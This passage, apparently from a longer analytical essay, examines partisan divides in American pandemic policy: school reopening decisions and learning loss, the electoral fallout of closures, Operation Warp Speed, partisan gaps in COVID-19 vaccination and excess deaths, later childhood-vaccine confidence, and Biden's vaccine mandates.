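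On July 7 Trump held a White House event about reopening schools. According to the White House transcript, he said some people were keeping schools closed because they thought it would help them politically, and he promised to pressure governors. His officials relied heavily on guidance from the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for American children's doctors. The AAP had written in June that planning "should start with a goal of having students physically present in school," and its president, Sally Goza, attended the event.

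Three days later Trump threatened to cut federal funding for schools that did not reopen. "If not open, why would the Federal Government give Funding?" he wrote. The same day the AAP issued a joint statement with the two largest teachers' unions, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the National Education Association, and the school superintendents' association. The four groups said they shared the goal of a safe return to school, but they opposed forcing schools to open where the virus was spreading quickly and called withholding money "a misguided approach" (American Academy of Pediatrics, 2020).

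Critics saw the joint statement as a retreat under political pressure, but Chalkbeat's *Pediatricians distance themselves from Trump’s school reopening push in new statement* (2020) suggests that the AAP's position changed less than that. The original guidance had already tied reopening to local infection rates, and Goza had told NPR two days earlier that schools should not have to open during a surge. Still, the AAP shifted its emphasis from the goal of reopening to the conditions for it, and did so alongside unions that opposed a quick return.

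Trump's demand does not seem to have widened the partisan gap much. When Gallup repeated its question in July, the share of all parents who wanted full-time school had fallen from 56% to 36%. Republican parents moved away from Trump's position in the same weeks that he argued for it most loudly (Washington Times, 2020). Parents in both parties were probably reacting to rising cases across the South and West.

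| View on fall 2020 | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents who want their own children in school full time (Gallup) | May 25–June 8 | 33% | 82% | 49 points |
| Parents who want their own children in school full time (Gallup) | July | 13% | About 67% | About 54 points |
| Adults who support in-person reopening (Good Morning America) | Summer | About 20% | 79% | About 59 points |
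| Adults who want local schools open five days a week (Pew) | Early August | 6% | 36% | 30 points |

The last two rows probably differ because Pew let people choose a mix of online and in-person teaching, and similar shares of both parties did. Pew also asked what schools should weigh in their decision (*Republicans, Democrats differ over factors K-12 schools should consider*, Pew Research Center, 2020). Among Democrats, 82% said the risk of students catching or spreading the virus deserved a lot of consideration, compared with 37% of Republicans. For students falling behind, the figures were 36% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. Yet the poll that Good Morning America reported found no significant difference between the parties in concern about children falling behind. Democrats apparently shared the worry but thought the virus mattered more.

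Views on school closures also differed by race and income. Pew found that 43% of Black adults wanted schools fully online, compared with 23% of white adults, and that poorer people were more likely than richer people to want this. Black Americans were dying of COVID-19 at higher rates and mostly vote Democratic, so part of the partisan gap may reflect how much danger people had seen around them.

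### What predicted whether a district reopened

*All States Close but Red Districts Reopen* (Grossmann, Reckhow and colleagues, 2021) documented that governors of both parties left most decisions about fall reopening to local districts. Four states with Republican governors (Arkansas, Florida, Iowa and Texas) required schools to offer in-person teaching in at least some grades. Elsewhere, thousands of school boards had to decide whether to reopen in person. Of the 100 largest districts, 74 began the year fully remote.

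Every district had to adopt a reopening plan at about the same time, which allowed Hartney and Finger (2021), in *Politics, Markets, and Pandemics*, to compare the plans of roughly 10,000 districts with Trump's share of the 2016 vote, the strength of the teachers' union, local infections and the number of Catholic schools nearby. Districts with more Trump voters were far more likely to open in person, and districts with stronger unions relied more on remote teaching. Districts in counties with more Catholic schools were somewhat more likely to open in person, perhaps because they feared losing students to schools that were open.

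Local infection rates had little bearing on whether schools started remotely in this analysis. A district with 20 cases per 10,000 residents was only 1 percentage point more likely to start remotely than a district with none, according to Education Week (2020), which described an early version of the study. However, the study used cases from the two weeks before late August, and many districts had decided by then. Cases that month were also high in parts of the Republican South and low in the Northeast, where school boards could have been cautious because they remembered the severe outbreak that spring.

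The measure of union strength also has problems. Hartney and Finger had no direct measure for most districts, so they used district size, reasoning that larger districts have stronger unions. But large districts also tend to be urban, with crowded buildings and many children who ride buses, and these conditions could have delayed reopening whatever the union wanted.

Brookings' *Teachers’ unions* describes a study that used a different measure of union strength, the length of the union's contract, because strong unions can usually secure more detailed rules on working conditions. The researchers followed 250 of the largest districts through the fall. Districts with longer contracts were less likely to open in person at any point and taught remotely for more weeks. Trump's vote share and the percentage of white students also predicted reopening, but the county's hospitalization rate did not.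 Districts whose unions posted forceful messages on Facebook were more likely to reopen fully, probably because unions protested where schools were about to reopen.

Teachers had nonpartisan reasons for resisting reopening. NPR (2020) reported that nearly a third were over 50. In Fairfax County, Virginia, the district offered families a choice between two days a week in class and fully remote lessons, and all three local unions opposed even that. The head of one said its members feared for their lives.

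The effects of unions and party are difficult to separate because strong unions and Democratic voters are concentrated in the same places. Adding Trump's vote share to a statistical model can cut the estimated effect of union strength by more than half. It is also unclear how party affected school closures. School boards may have taken cues from national politicians or given local parents what they wanted.

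Singer's 2025 review, *What can we learn from the research on public school reopening decisions*, found that few studies examined how school boards reached their decisions. It gives infections more weight than the two studies above, listing COVID-19 rates among the factors associated with reopening, along with party, unions and the makeup of the district. All these associations were strongest at the start of the school year and weakened later, so partisanship explains which districts opened in September 2020 better than which were open the next April.

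### Europe and the evidence on spread in schools

Several European countries reopened schools while American ones were still closed. Denmark brought younger children back on April 15, 2020. Norway followed later that month, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had begun reopening by mid-May, often with small groups or alternating days. Sweden never closed schools for most children under 16. In the United States, some large districts did not offer full-time classes to everyone until fall 2021. The Washington Times (2021) noted that American schools stayed closed longer than those in most other Western countries.

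The European example was weaker evidence for reopening American schools than critics of the closures often suggest. Much of Europe had far fewer infections in May than the United States had in August. Italy waited until September to reopen its schools, and Germany and England closed theirs again that winter. Teachers' unions outside the United States also resisted reopening. England's National Education Union, for example, opposed the government's plan to bring some children back on June 1.

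In July 2020 the evidence on spread in schools was mixed. Denmark had seen no clear rise in cases after reopening its schools, but an outbreak at a high school in Jerusalem had infected more than 170 students and staff. O'Leary (2020), in *Hearing on Examining How to Overcome Obstacles to Safely Reopen Schools*, told Congress for the American Academy of Pediatrics that children should return, but that schools needed money to do it safely. At the end of the month, the CDC reported that at least 260 people had caught the virus at a summer camp in Georgia.

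By January 2021 the case for opening was much stronger. Researchers had followed 11 North Carolina school districts for nine weeks, with more than 90,000 students and staff attending in person. Contact tracers attributed 32 infections to spread inside the schools and 773 to other places. These districts required masks and had chosen to open, so the result did not prove that a crowded city school would be as safe. But a board that stayed fully remote that winter could cite less uncertainty than it could have in August.

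The public's priorities were also changing. Center of the American Experiment's *More Americans see academic concerns as bigger factor than health risks* describes a later Pew survey in which 61% of adults said that schools deciding whether to reopen should give a lot of consideration to students falling behind, up from 48% in summer 2020.

### The CDC guidance of February 2021

President Biden took office promising to reopen most schools within 100 days. On February 12, 2021, the CDC published guidance that made this hard. It recommended six feet between students in most circumstances, and many classrooms could not hold a full class at that distance. Most of the country was then in counties with at least 100 new cases per 100,000 people in a week. In those counties, the agency advised part-time attendance for younger children. It advised remote teaching for older students there unless their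 schools could follow every precaution. The CDC did say schools could open before teachers were vaccinated.

In May the *New York Post* published emails showing that the AFT had commented on a draft of the CDC's guidance. The CDC had adopted two of the union's suggestions almost word for word, one about alternative work for teachers at high risk from the disease and the other saying that the agency might have to revise the guidance if a new variant spread. Republicans accused the agency of letting a Democratic ally write its scientific guidance. The CDC replied that it routinely consulted groups affected by its advice, and the AFT said that dozens of other organizations had also commented.

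The emails show that the union had access and used it, but not that it was responsible for the most restrictive parts, since neither change set the case thresholds or the six-foot rule. In March the CDC cut the recommended distance to three feet in most classrooms with universal masking, even though the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, questioned the change. Still, the consultation gave parents who already suspected political motives a documented reason to do so.

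### How much learning children lost

Goldhaber, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *The Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction During the Pandemic*, used test scores from 2.1 million students in grades 3 to 8, at about 10,000 schools. For each student they calculated

loss = expected growth − actual growth, from fall 2019 to fall 2021

The economists based expected growth on the progress similar students had made between fall 2017 and fall 2019. Students counted as similar if they had the same earlier score and matched on traits such as race and their school's poverty level. The economists also adjusted for any pre-pandemic difference in growth between schools that later went remote and schools that did not, so a weakness the remote schools already had cannot explain the results.

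The table gives the additional loss in math compared with schools at the same poverty level that taught in person all year. Losses are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores vary.

| School | Hybrid all year | Remote all year |
|---|---|---|
| Low poverty | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| High poverty | 0.15 | 0.36 |

Children in districts that taught in person all year lost about 15% of a normal year's progress in math. Children in districts that were remote or hybrid for most of the year lost about 27% where poverty was low and almost 40% where it was high. Reading losses were smaller but followed a similar pattern. High-poverty schools also spent about five and a half more weeks in remote teaching than other schools. Poorer adults and Black and Hispanic adults were the most likely to want schools online in summer 2020, and many of the children who lost the most came from these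 groups.

Goldhaber and colleagues acknowledge that remote teaching may not have caused all of the difference. Families in some districts may have been under more stress, which could have lowered scores and also led officials to keep schools closed. *Pandemic Schooling Mode and Student Test Scores* (Jack, Halloran and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by comparing districts in the same state and commuting area, where infections and job losses were likely to be similar. Across 11 states, the share of students who passed state math tests fell an average of 12.8 points between 2019 and 2021. The paper estimates that pass rates fell 13.4 points less in math, and 8.3 points less in English, where schools were fully in person.

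In October 2022, the first Education Recovery Scorecard, a project led by researchers at Harvard and Stanford that puts state tests on a common scale, seemed to contradict this. Remote districts had lost more on average, but many districts that opened had lost more than districts that stayed remote, according to Chalkbeat's *Remote learning not ‘primary’ driver of academic losses, new analysis suggests* (2022). Both conclusions can be true, because Goldhaber and colleagues had called remote teaching "a primary driver" of the widening gaps between groups of students, not of the total loss. Every school had closed in spring 2020, and illness, absences and stress affected students everywhere. In a later analysis that the Las Vegas Sun reprinted, a community's poverty rate and the length of its closures had roughly equal effects.

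### Recovery by 2025 and 2026

In spring 2024, the average student was still nearly half a grade level behind the average student in 2019, according to the *Education Recovery Scorecard* (2025) from Harvard University's Center for Education Policy Research. Drawing on the same research, The 74, an education news site, reported that 94% of elementary and middle school students lived in districts that had not fully recovered in both math and reading.

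Harvard Graduate School of Education's *New Education Scorecard Finds “U-Shaped Recovery”* (2026) summarizes the next edition, which has data through spring 2025. Math scores had been rising since 2022, while reading scores kept falling until 2024 and then showed the first signs of improvement. CBS News reported that students remained nearly half a grade behind in reading. Scores had improved most in the richest and the poorest districts, and federal relief money seems to account for most of the gain in the poorest.

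The 2026 edition also suggests that closures were not the only cause of the problems since. Progress in both subjects had stalled in 2013, and reading scores fell as fast in 2017–2019 as in 2019–2022. About 23% of students were still missing large amounts of school in 2024–25, compared with 15% before the pandemic.

The test-score gap between districts that reopened early and late has mostly faded. A more recent Chalkbeat column describes work by the economists Emily Oster and Clare Halloran, who compared otherwise similar districts in the same state. The share of students who were proficient was only 1 to 2 percentage points lower in districts that had been fully remote in 2020–21 than in those that had reopened quickly. Oster, a prominent critic of the closures, called the remaining difference "largely insignificant." Even districts that reopened quickly were still below their old scores.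 The comparison leaves out students who have since finished eighth grade, and it does not measure the effect of the spring 2020 closures, which affected everyone.

Education Next's *Red States Have Seen Less Learning Loss* finds that scores on the national test fell more steeply between 2019 and 2024 in Democratic states than in Republican ones. Closures are one likely reason, but the states also differed in what they did afterward. The Scorecard lists ten states that had avoided major reforms in how schools teach reading, and none of them improved in reading after 2022. Education Next classifies six of the ten as Democratic and only one as Republican.

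### Whether closures cost Democrats votes

In November 2021 Republican Glenn Youngkin won Virginia's governorship by 2 points, a year after Biden had carried the state by 10. Youngkin had campaigned against school closures, and NPR reported that Virginia had offered the seventh-fewest days of in-person teaching of any state in the previous school year. Many commentators concluded that angry parents had decided the race.

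Michael Hartney, the political scientist who had studied reopening plans with Finger, tested this by comparing Youngkin's gains over Trump's 2020 result in different parts of the state. After controlling for Trump's vote share and the share of white voters, he found that Youngkin had gained somewhat more where schools had been slow to offer full-time classes, according to Chalkbeat's *Did school closures help Youngkin win in Virginia?* (2021). But Youngkin improved on Trump in every part of Virginia, including places where schools had opened sooner, so local closures account for only part of the swing. The comparison could understate their effect, though, since people who read about closed schools elsewhere in the state may have been angry too.

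Hartney and his coauthor Renu Mukherjee also concluded that closures had mattered more than disputes over diversity programs, Boston College reported. They explained in City Journal that they judged a district's commitment to such programs by signs like its mission statement and whether it employed a diversity officer. Few voters would have known about either, so this conclusion is less certain. A widely circulated Democratic memo also ranked closures above race in the classroom, but on even weaker evidence. The New Republic points out that it rested on an online focus group of 18 suburban Biden voters.

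Other elections that year give mixed evidence on whether school closures hurt Democrats. New Jersey, where in-person teaching had also been scarce, swung toward the Republicans by about as much as Virginia, though it narrowly reelected its Democratic governor. But Biden's approval had fallen sharply since the summer, which could also help explain both swings, and the president's party had lost all but one of Virginia's governor's races since the 1970s. In California, one of the slowest states to reopen, 62% of voters voted in September against recalling Governor Gavin Newsom, the same share that had elected him in 2018.

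The clearest backlash came in San Francisco, a city with very few Republicans. On February 15, 2022, voters there removed three members of the school board by margins of more than two to one. The city's public middle and high schools had stayed closed to most students for over a year, and the city government had sued its own school district to make it reopen. During the closures, the board had voted to rename 44 schools, including one named after Abraham Lincoln. It had also ended selective admissions at Lowell High School. That decision angered many Asian American families, as did old tweets by Alison Collins, one of the three members. The result doesn't show how much each grievance mattered. The recall also didn't hurt the Democrats as a party, since the Democratic mayor, London Breed, supported it and appointed the replacements.

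School closures had no clear wider effect on the November 2022 elections. Newsom and Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois, whose states had both relied heavily on remote teaching, won reelection easily. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who had required schools to open, won by 19 points, up from less than half a point in 2018. Abortion, inflation and the candidates also affected these races, so the results are only suggestive evidence about schools.

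## COVID-19 vaccines

The Trump administration funded the COVID-19 vaccines, but Republicans ended up much less likely than Democrats to take them. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan et al., 2023) reports that 91% of Democrats were vaccinated by October 2021, compared with 62% of Republicans. In polls from July 2020, when the vaccine was still Trump's project, Republicans were already far less willing than Democrats to take it. This doesn't fit well with the common explanation that Republicans turned against the vaccines once President Biden was promoting them.

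### How Operation Warp Speed worked

Developing a vaccine generally takes ten years or more, partly because companies usually wait for good trial results before paying for large-scale production, since a failed vaccine would leave them with useless doses. Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the federal health and defense departments, moved much of that risk to taxpayers. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, reports that companies began large-scale manufacturing while their trials were still running. Officials called this "at-risk" investment.

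The program also supported six vaccines that used different technologies, so that one scientific failure would not stop them all. If each vaccine had a 50% chance of failing (an invented figure) and the failures were independent, the chance of all six failing would be 0.5⁶, or under 2%. Vaccines that share a technology are more likely to fail together, so the range of technologies matters as well as the number of vaccines.

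The government's other main tool was advance purchase. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine succeeded, according to the encyclopedia article *Operation Warp Speed*. Pfizer paid for its own development but knew it had a buyer. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) shows that Moderna received federal money for development as well as for doses.

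Companies saved more time by combining trial phases or running them at the same time, and some did animal studies alongside human trials. But all of them gathered safety data from a small number of people before starting their largest trials. The first two vaccines were about 95% effective in those trials. The first Americans outside a trial received a dose on December 14, 2020, seven months after Trump presented the program. By then the government had committed about $13 billion. Production fell behind the goal of 300 million doses, with 63.7 million released by the end of January 2021.

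The program produced vaccines quickly, but the speed that Trump advertised made it harder to persuade people to take them.

### Willingness to be vaccinated in 2020

In May and June 2020, party was already strongly associated with whether people intended to get vaccinated, according to *Why are some people reluctant to be vaccinated for COVID-19?*. Gallup then repeatedly asked whether people would take a free, FDA-approved vaccine. Its figures for early 2021 are as reported by Good Morning America.

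| Willing to be vaccinated (Gallup) | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 78% | 37% | 41 points |
| September 2020 | 53% | 49% | 4 points |
| November 2020 | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| December 2020 | 83% | 45% | 38 points |
| Early 2021 | 91% | 51% | 40 points |

The gap nearly vanished in September, when Trump was saying that a vaccine could be ready by Election Day. Republicans became more willing to get vaccinated, and Democrats became much less willing. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Now Divided Over Whether To Get COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) found that 86% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans worried more that the approval process would move too fast than too slowly. In the same survey, 58% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said they would probably or definitely take a vaccine if one were available that day.

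Democrats seem to have distrusted the approval process more than vaccines in general. Also in September, the health research organization KFF (2020) asked about a free vaccine that scientists had determined to be safe, and 77% of Democrats said they would take it, compared with 53% who told Gallup they would take an FDA-approved one. Republicans answered both questions nearly the same way (47% and 49%).

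Senator Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice president, expressed this distrust at the debate on October 7. She said she would be first in line for a vaccine if doctors recommended it, but that if Trump told people to take it, "I'm not taking it." Republicans later cited the remark as proof that Democrats had politicized the vaccine first. The remark can't have caused the fall in Democrats' willingness to be vaccinated, because Gallup had recorded that fall the month before, and Democrats became more willing after the debate. But Harris had already said in September that she would not rely on Trump's word alone, and The Hill's *Willingness to get COVID-19 vaccine up 13 points since September* reports that Gallup thought this earlier statement might have influenced people.

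An experiment that month supports the idea that Democrats were reacting to Trump. In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) asked 14,946 people how likely they would be to take a safe and effective vaccine, and randomly varied who had endorsed it. Trump's endorsement lowered the share who said they were likely to take it by about 9 percentage points on average. It lowered intentions among Democrats but raised them among strong Republicans. Anthony Fauci's endorsement raised intentions by about 5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When the question named both men as endorsers, the effect of Trump's endorsement disappeared.

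### Who was vaccinated in 2021

Democrats' reluctance was gone by early 2021, before most of them could get an appointment, while Republicans' willingness had not changed much. The partisan gap in vaccinations was small at first, presumably because doses were scarce and states gave priority to older people and health workers. In April, the vaccination rate was 2.2 percentage points higher in counties Biden had won than in counties Trump had won. By mid-September the difference was 12.9 points, according to Brookings' *For COVID-19 vaccinations, party affiliation matters more than race and ethnicity*.

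The vaccination gap between Black and white adults nearly closed over the same period, which suggests that early reluctance did not have to last. In Pew's September 2020 survey, 32% of Black adults and 52% of white adults intended to be vaccinated, a wider gap than the one between the parties. A year later, about 70% of Black adults and 71% of white adults had received at least one dose, as had 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, according to a KFF survey reported in Salon's *The race gap in vaccinations is closing; the politics gap is not* (2021).

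KFF's *Unvaccinated Adults are Now More Than Three Times as Likely to Lean* (2021) found that Republicans and people who leaned Republican made up 41% of adults but 60% of unvaccinated adults. Party predicted vaccination better than age, race, education or insurance did. But most Republicans were vaccinated, and a larger share had received a dose than had told Gallup early that year that they would, so some reluctant Republicans evidently changed their minds. Those who did not were often firmly opposed, and 23% of Republicans told KFF they would "definitely not" get vaccinated, compared with 4% of Democrats.

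### Why fewer Republicans were willing

The idea that Republicans rejected the vaccine because Biden had become president has some precedent. Ipekci and colleagues cite pre-pandemic research in which people who opposed the sitting president were less likely to follow federal vaccination advice. Partisans also revise their view of the economy when the presidency changes parties. Gallup's index of economic confidence rose 73 points among Republicans and fell 23 among Democrats between October 2016 and February 2017, around Trump's first inauguration.

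If the same thing had happened with vaccines, Republicans' willingness would have dropped in early 2021. Instead it rose slightly, and the partisan gap was about the same as in August 2020. The change of president may have reassured Democrats, but most of the recovery in their willingness came before the inauguration, and the excellent trial results announced in November could explain much of it. Republicans might have become more willing if Trump had won and promoted the vaccines from the White House.

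The gap's early appearance fits better with differences in how dangerous people thought the virus was. These differences dated from March 2020, and someone who expects a mild illness has less reason to accept a new vaccine. They probably aren't the whole explanation, because among people who said in September 2020 that they did not plan to get vaccinated, 76% gave side effects as a major reason and only 31% said they did not think they needed a vaccine.

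Worry about side effects depends partly on whether people trust those who say a vaccine is safe. In a November 2020 Pew survey, republished by YubaNet, 55% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. Larsen and colleagues found that in spring 2021, 39% of unvaccinated Republicans had great confidence in Trump's advice on the vaccine, 35% in their own doctor's and 16% in the scientific community's. By late summer, the figure for doctors had dropped to 23%, possibly because the more trusting people had been vaccinated by then and were no longer counted in the group.

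Some of this distrust predated COVID-19. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes a survey, taken after the 2016 election, in which Trump voters were more hesitant about vaccines than other voters. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for conservatism and belief in conspiracy theories. In a follow-up experiment, Trump's supporters became more hesitant after reading his old anti-vaccine tweets.

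Prior infection gave some people a reasonable argument against vaccination. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican and a doctor, said in May 2021 that he would not get vaccinated because he had recovered from COVID-19. He was right that infection gives substantial protection, and Republicans may have been infected more often by then because they took fewer precautions. But prior infection can't explain the partisan gap in summer 2020, when few Americans had been infected.

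The media's contribution is hard to estimate because, as with masks and drugs, people chose what to watch. Fox News hosts often questioned the vaccination campaign, and Larsen and colleagues cite research finding that the channel influenced its viewers' attitudes toward pandemic advice.

Party loyalty may have made all these differences larger. Ipekci and colleagues describe a 2021 survey of 1,427 Americans about whether they intended to get vaccinated. Among people who thought the country was not very polarized, Republicans' odds of intending to get vaccinated were about 0.6 times Democrats' odds, a difference that chance could explain. Among people who thought it was highly polarized, Republicans' odds were only 0.1 times Democrats' odds. Seeing politics as a conflict between two camps may make people follow their own more closely. Alternatively, strong partisans may be more likely both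 to see politics that way and to hold their party's view of vaccines.

The evidence suggests that Republicans feared the virus less and trusted scientists less from the start, and that no one they trusted did enough to change their minds. Trump was the obvious person to try, but he was vaccinated privately in January 2021 and did little to publicize his support for the vaccines after he left office.

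### Whether Republican leaders could have changed minds

Several experiments tested whether endorsements from Republican leaders would make people more willing to get vaccinated. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned unvaccinated Republicans to see an endorsement by Republican leaders, an endorsement by Democratic leaders or neutral material. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 5.7% higher than the neutral group and 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic one. The Republican endorsement seemed to work by changing what people believed Republican politicians wanted them to do. The Democratic endorsement made Republicans less likely to say they would encourage others to get vaccinated.

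*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) reports a smaller experiment, which tested short videos of Trump and of a public health expert on 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who saw Trump endorse the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get it. With so few people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller.

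Baxter-King and colleagues got less encouraging results when they repeated their experiment in spring 2021 with 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated. No endorser, including Trump, clearly raised intentions to get vaccinated on average. Endorsements by Biden and Barack Obama lowered them by about 10 points, and the effects did not differ clearly by party. These results may differ from those of the other experiments because this one only named the endorser in a line of text, which is less persuasive than watching Trump recommend the vaccine himself.

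Factual information worked better in the same project. In October 2022, the researchers told vaccinated people who had not had a booster that doctors expected a winter surge and that boosters protected against severe disease. This raised the share who intended to get a booster by more than 8 percentage points, with similar increases in both parties. Other information had almost no effect, but none of it widened the partisan gap.

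All of these studies measured what people said they would do. Larsen and colleagues measured vaccinations. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 to show a 27-second advertisement on YouTube, in which Trump told Fox News that he would recommend the vaccine "to a lot of people that don't want to get it." They chose counties where under half of residents were vaccinated and randomly selected 1,014 of them to receive the ads. About 6 million people saw one. The researchers then estimated

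vaccinations = β × (selected county, after October 14) + county effect + date effect + adjustment for population

After the campaign began, the average selected county had an estimated 103 additional first doses. This amounts to about 104,000 across all the selected counties, at a cost of roughly one dollar per additional dose.

The estimate is very uncertain. Larsen and colleagues report a P value of 0.097, but from a test that can detect only an increase. The usual test, which also allows for a decrease, would give about 0.19, and the 95% range runs from about 50 fewer vaccinations per county to about 250 more. The result was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured vaccination rates and gave more populous counties more weight. The estimate implies that one in every 58 viewers got vaccinated because of an ad that most of them skipped, which would be a remarkable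 effect for any ad. The researchers acknowledge that an ad without Trump might have worked as well.

The ads seemed to work better in counties where Trump had won less than about 69% of the vote, so his most loyal supporters were not necessarily the easiest for him to persuade. At an event in Dallas on December 19, 2021, the broadcaster Bill O'Reilly asked Trump whether he had received a booster. Trump said yes, and some of the audience booed. He told them to stop and said they were a very small group. According to Larsen and colleagues, crowds had also booed several of his other vaccine endorsements that fall.

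A few hecklers don't represent Republican voters, but their boos suggest that leaders have limited influence over their supporters' views. A year earlier, when many people were still undecided about the vaccines, Trump's endorsement might have persuaded them. By late 2021, his audience had heard many other conservatives criticize the vaccines, and some listeners had come to see refusing them as part of their politics.

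Trump's vice president, Mike Pence, set an early example by getting vaccinated on television on December 18, 2020. Morning Consult's *Pence’s Televised COVID-19 Inoculation Wasn’t a Shot in the Arm* reports that the share of Republicans willing to get vaccinated stayed at about 48%. But the poll ran from December 17 to 19, so some people answered before the broadcast and others may not have heard about it yet.

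### Deaths among Republicans and Democrats

The best evidence that the vaccination gap cost lives comes from Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*. They matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio from 2018 to 2021 with voter records from 2017, which allowed them to compare individuals instead of counties. For each party they calculated

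excess death rate = (observed deaths − expected deaths) / expected deaths

The expected deaths are based on the pattern in 2018 and 2019 for people of the same party, age group and county, so a lasting difference in health between the parties would not appear as excess deaths. The last column below compares Republicans and Democrats of similar age in the same state and week.

| Period | Republican excess deaths | Democratic excess deaths | Adjusted difference |
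|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020–March 2021, before all adults could get a vaccine | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| April–December 2021, after all adults could get one | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |

The difference between Republican and Democratic excess death rates could be due to chance in the first period but not in the second, when the Republican rate was 43% higher. The difference was largest in counties with low vaccination rates.

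Before the vaccines, Republicans had also been less careful than Democrats about distancing and masks, yet excess deaths rose by similar amounts in both parties in the winter of 2020–21. Canes-Wrone and colleagues found that differences in isolation were shrinking by September 2021, so those differences are unlikely to explain the later gap in excess deaths. But the gap in mask wearing was growing, so vaccines may not account for all of the gap in deaths.

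The study has other weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues did not know which individuals were vaccinated or what they died of, and their database covers only about 83.5% of American deaths. The difference between the parties was mostly in Ohio. In Florida it was smaller and generally not statistically significant. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate over the whole pandemic. Republicans and Democrats may also have differed in illnesses, income or insurance in ways that affected death rates more once the Delta variant arrived.

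County studies, however, found a partisan gap in deaths before vaccines were widely available. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* found that between October 2020 and February 2021, death rates in Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules were up to three times those in Democratic-leaning counties. The comparison controlled for several measures of social vulnerability, but county data can't show whether the people who died were Republicans. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, a 2026 study that tracked individuals, found a consistently significant link between politics and mortality only after 2020.

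Lower vaccination probably killed many Republicans from the summer of 2021 onward, but both parties had already suffered heavy losses by then.

### Other vaccines

The partisan gap has spread to flu vaccines and some childhood vaccines, but much less to the oldest and best-known ones. The first three rows of the table come from a KFF survey of 1,426 adults in January 2026, shortly after the federal government stopped recommending those vaccines for all children. The fourth row comes from CIDRAP's *Surveys find strong confidence in childhood vaccines but deepening partisan divides*, and the last three from a Pew survey that The 19th (2025) reported.

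| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children | January 2026 | 79% | 28% | 51 points |
| Confident that flu vaccines are safe for children | January 2026 | 82% | 52% | 30 points |
| Confident that hepatitis B vaccines are safe for children | January 2026 | 85% | 61% | 24 points |
| Benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine outweigh its risks | Late 2025 | 92% | 78% | 14 points |
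| Parents highly confident that childhood vaccines are effective | Late 2025 | 71% | 45% | 26 points |
| Parents highly confident that childhood vaccines have had enough safety testing | Late 2025 | 63% | 29% | 34 points |
| Parents highly confident in the childhood vaccine schedule | Late 2025 | 58% | 27% | 31 points |

Parents are more divided on general questions about vaccine testing and the vaccine schedule than adults are on a question about the measles vaccine. This is partly because the figures for parents include only those who were "extremely" or "very" confident. But people can also support the vaccines they know while distrusting the system that approves new ones. KFF reports that in the January survey, at least eight in ten people in each party were confident in the safety of the measles and polio vaccines. A 2025 survey by KFF and *The Washington Post* found that large majorities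 of parents in both parties also supported requiring these two vaccines for public school.

Behavior also differs somewhat by party. AONL's *One in six parents delays or skips a vaccine for children* reports that in that survey, 16% of all parents and 22% of Republican parents said they had delayed or skipped a childhood vaccine other than those for flu and COVID-19. Homeschooling was a much stronger predictor, with 46% of homeschooling parents saying they had done so. KFF (2026) reported in June that childhood vaccination rates were still falling while measles cases rose, but national rates don't show how much of the decline is among Republicans.

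The COVID-19 dispute may not have caused all of this. Some conservatives distrusted vaccines before 2020, and since 2025 Republicans have heard new doubts from Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist. KFF's *MAGA and MAHA Parents Are More Likely Than Others To Think* (2026) found that parents who support Trump's political movement were more likely than others to think the government had been recommending too many childhood vaccines. Without a survey that followed the same parents from before the pandemic, it is hard to separate the effect of the COVID-19 dispute on their views from the effect of what they have heard since.

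## Vaccine mandates

Many Americans who accepted a COVID-19 vaccine still objected to rules that required one. In an AP-NORC poll in late September 2021, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about a quarter of Republicans approved of President Biden's plan to make large employers require vaccination or weekly tests. Since 58% of Republicans had received at least one dose by then, at least about a third of Republicans had taken the vaccine without approving of the plan.

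People in other settings made the same distinction. *Psychological reactance, misinformation, and distrust* describes a focus group participant who began with "I am not an anti-vaxxer" and thought it was great that older people could get the vaccine, but called requirements for work, school and travel an overreach. *COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates* reports that some vaccinated staff and students at an Australian university opposed its mandate, including one who said, "We are a University—not a State."

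### The federal measures

In December 2020, President-elect Biden said he did not think vaccination should be mandatory. By the next summer, vaccinations had slowed and the Delta variant was spreading. On September 9, 2021, he announced requirements for about 100 million workers and told the unvaccinated that "our patience is wearing thin." The Pentagon had issued its own vaccine mandate two weeks earlier.

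| Who had to comply | Alternative to vaccination | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 84 million workers at companies with 100 or more employees | Weekly tests and a mask | The Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022 |
| About 10 million workers at health facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money | Medical or religious exemption only | The Supreme Court allowed the rule; the government ended it in 2023 |
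| Employees of federal contractors | Medical or religious exemption only | Courts blocked the order in December 2021; Biden revoked it in May 2023 |
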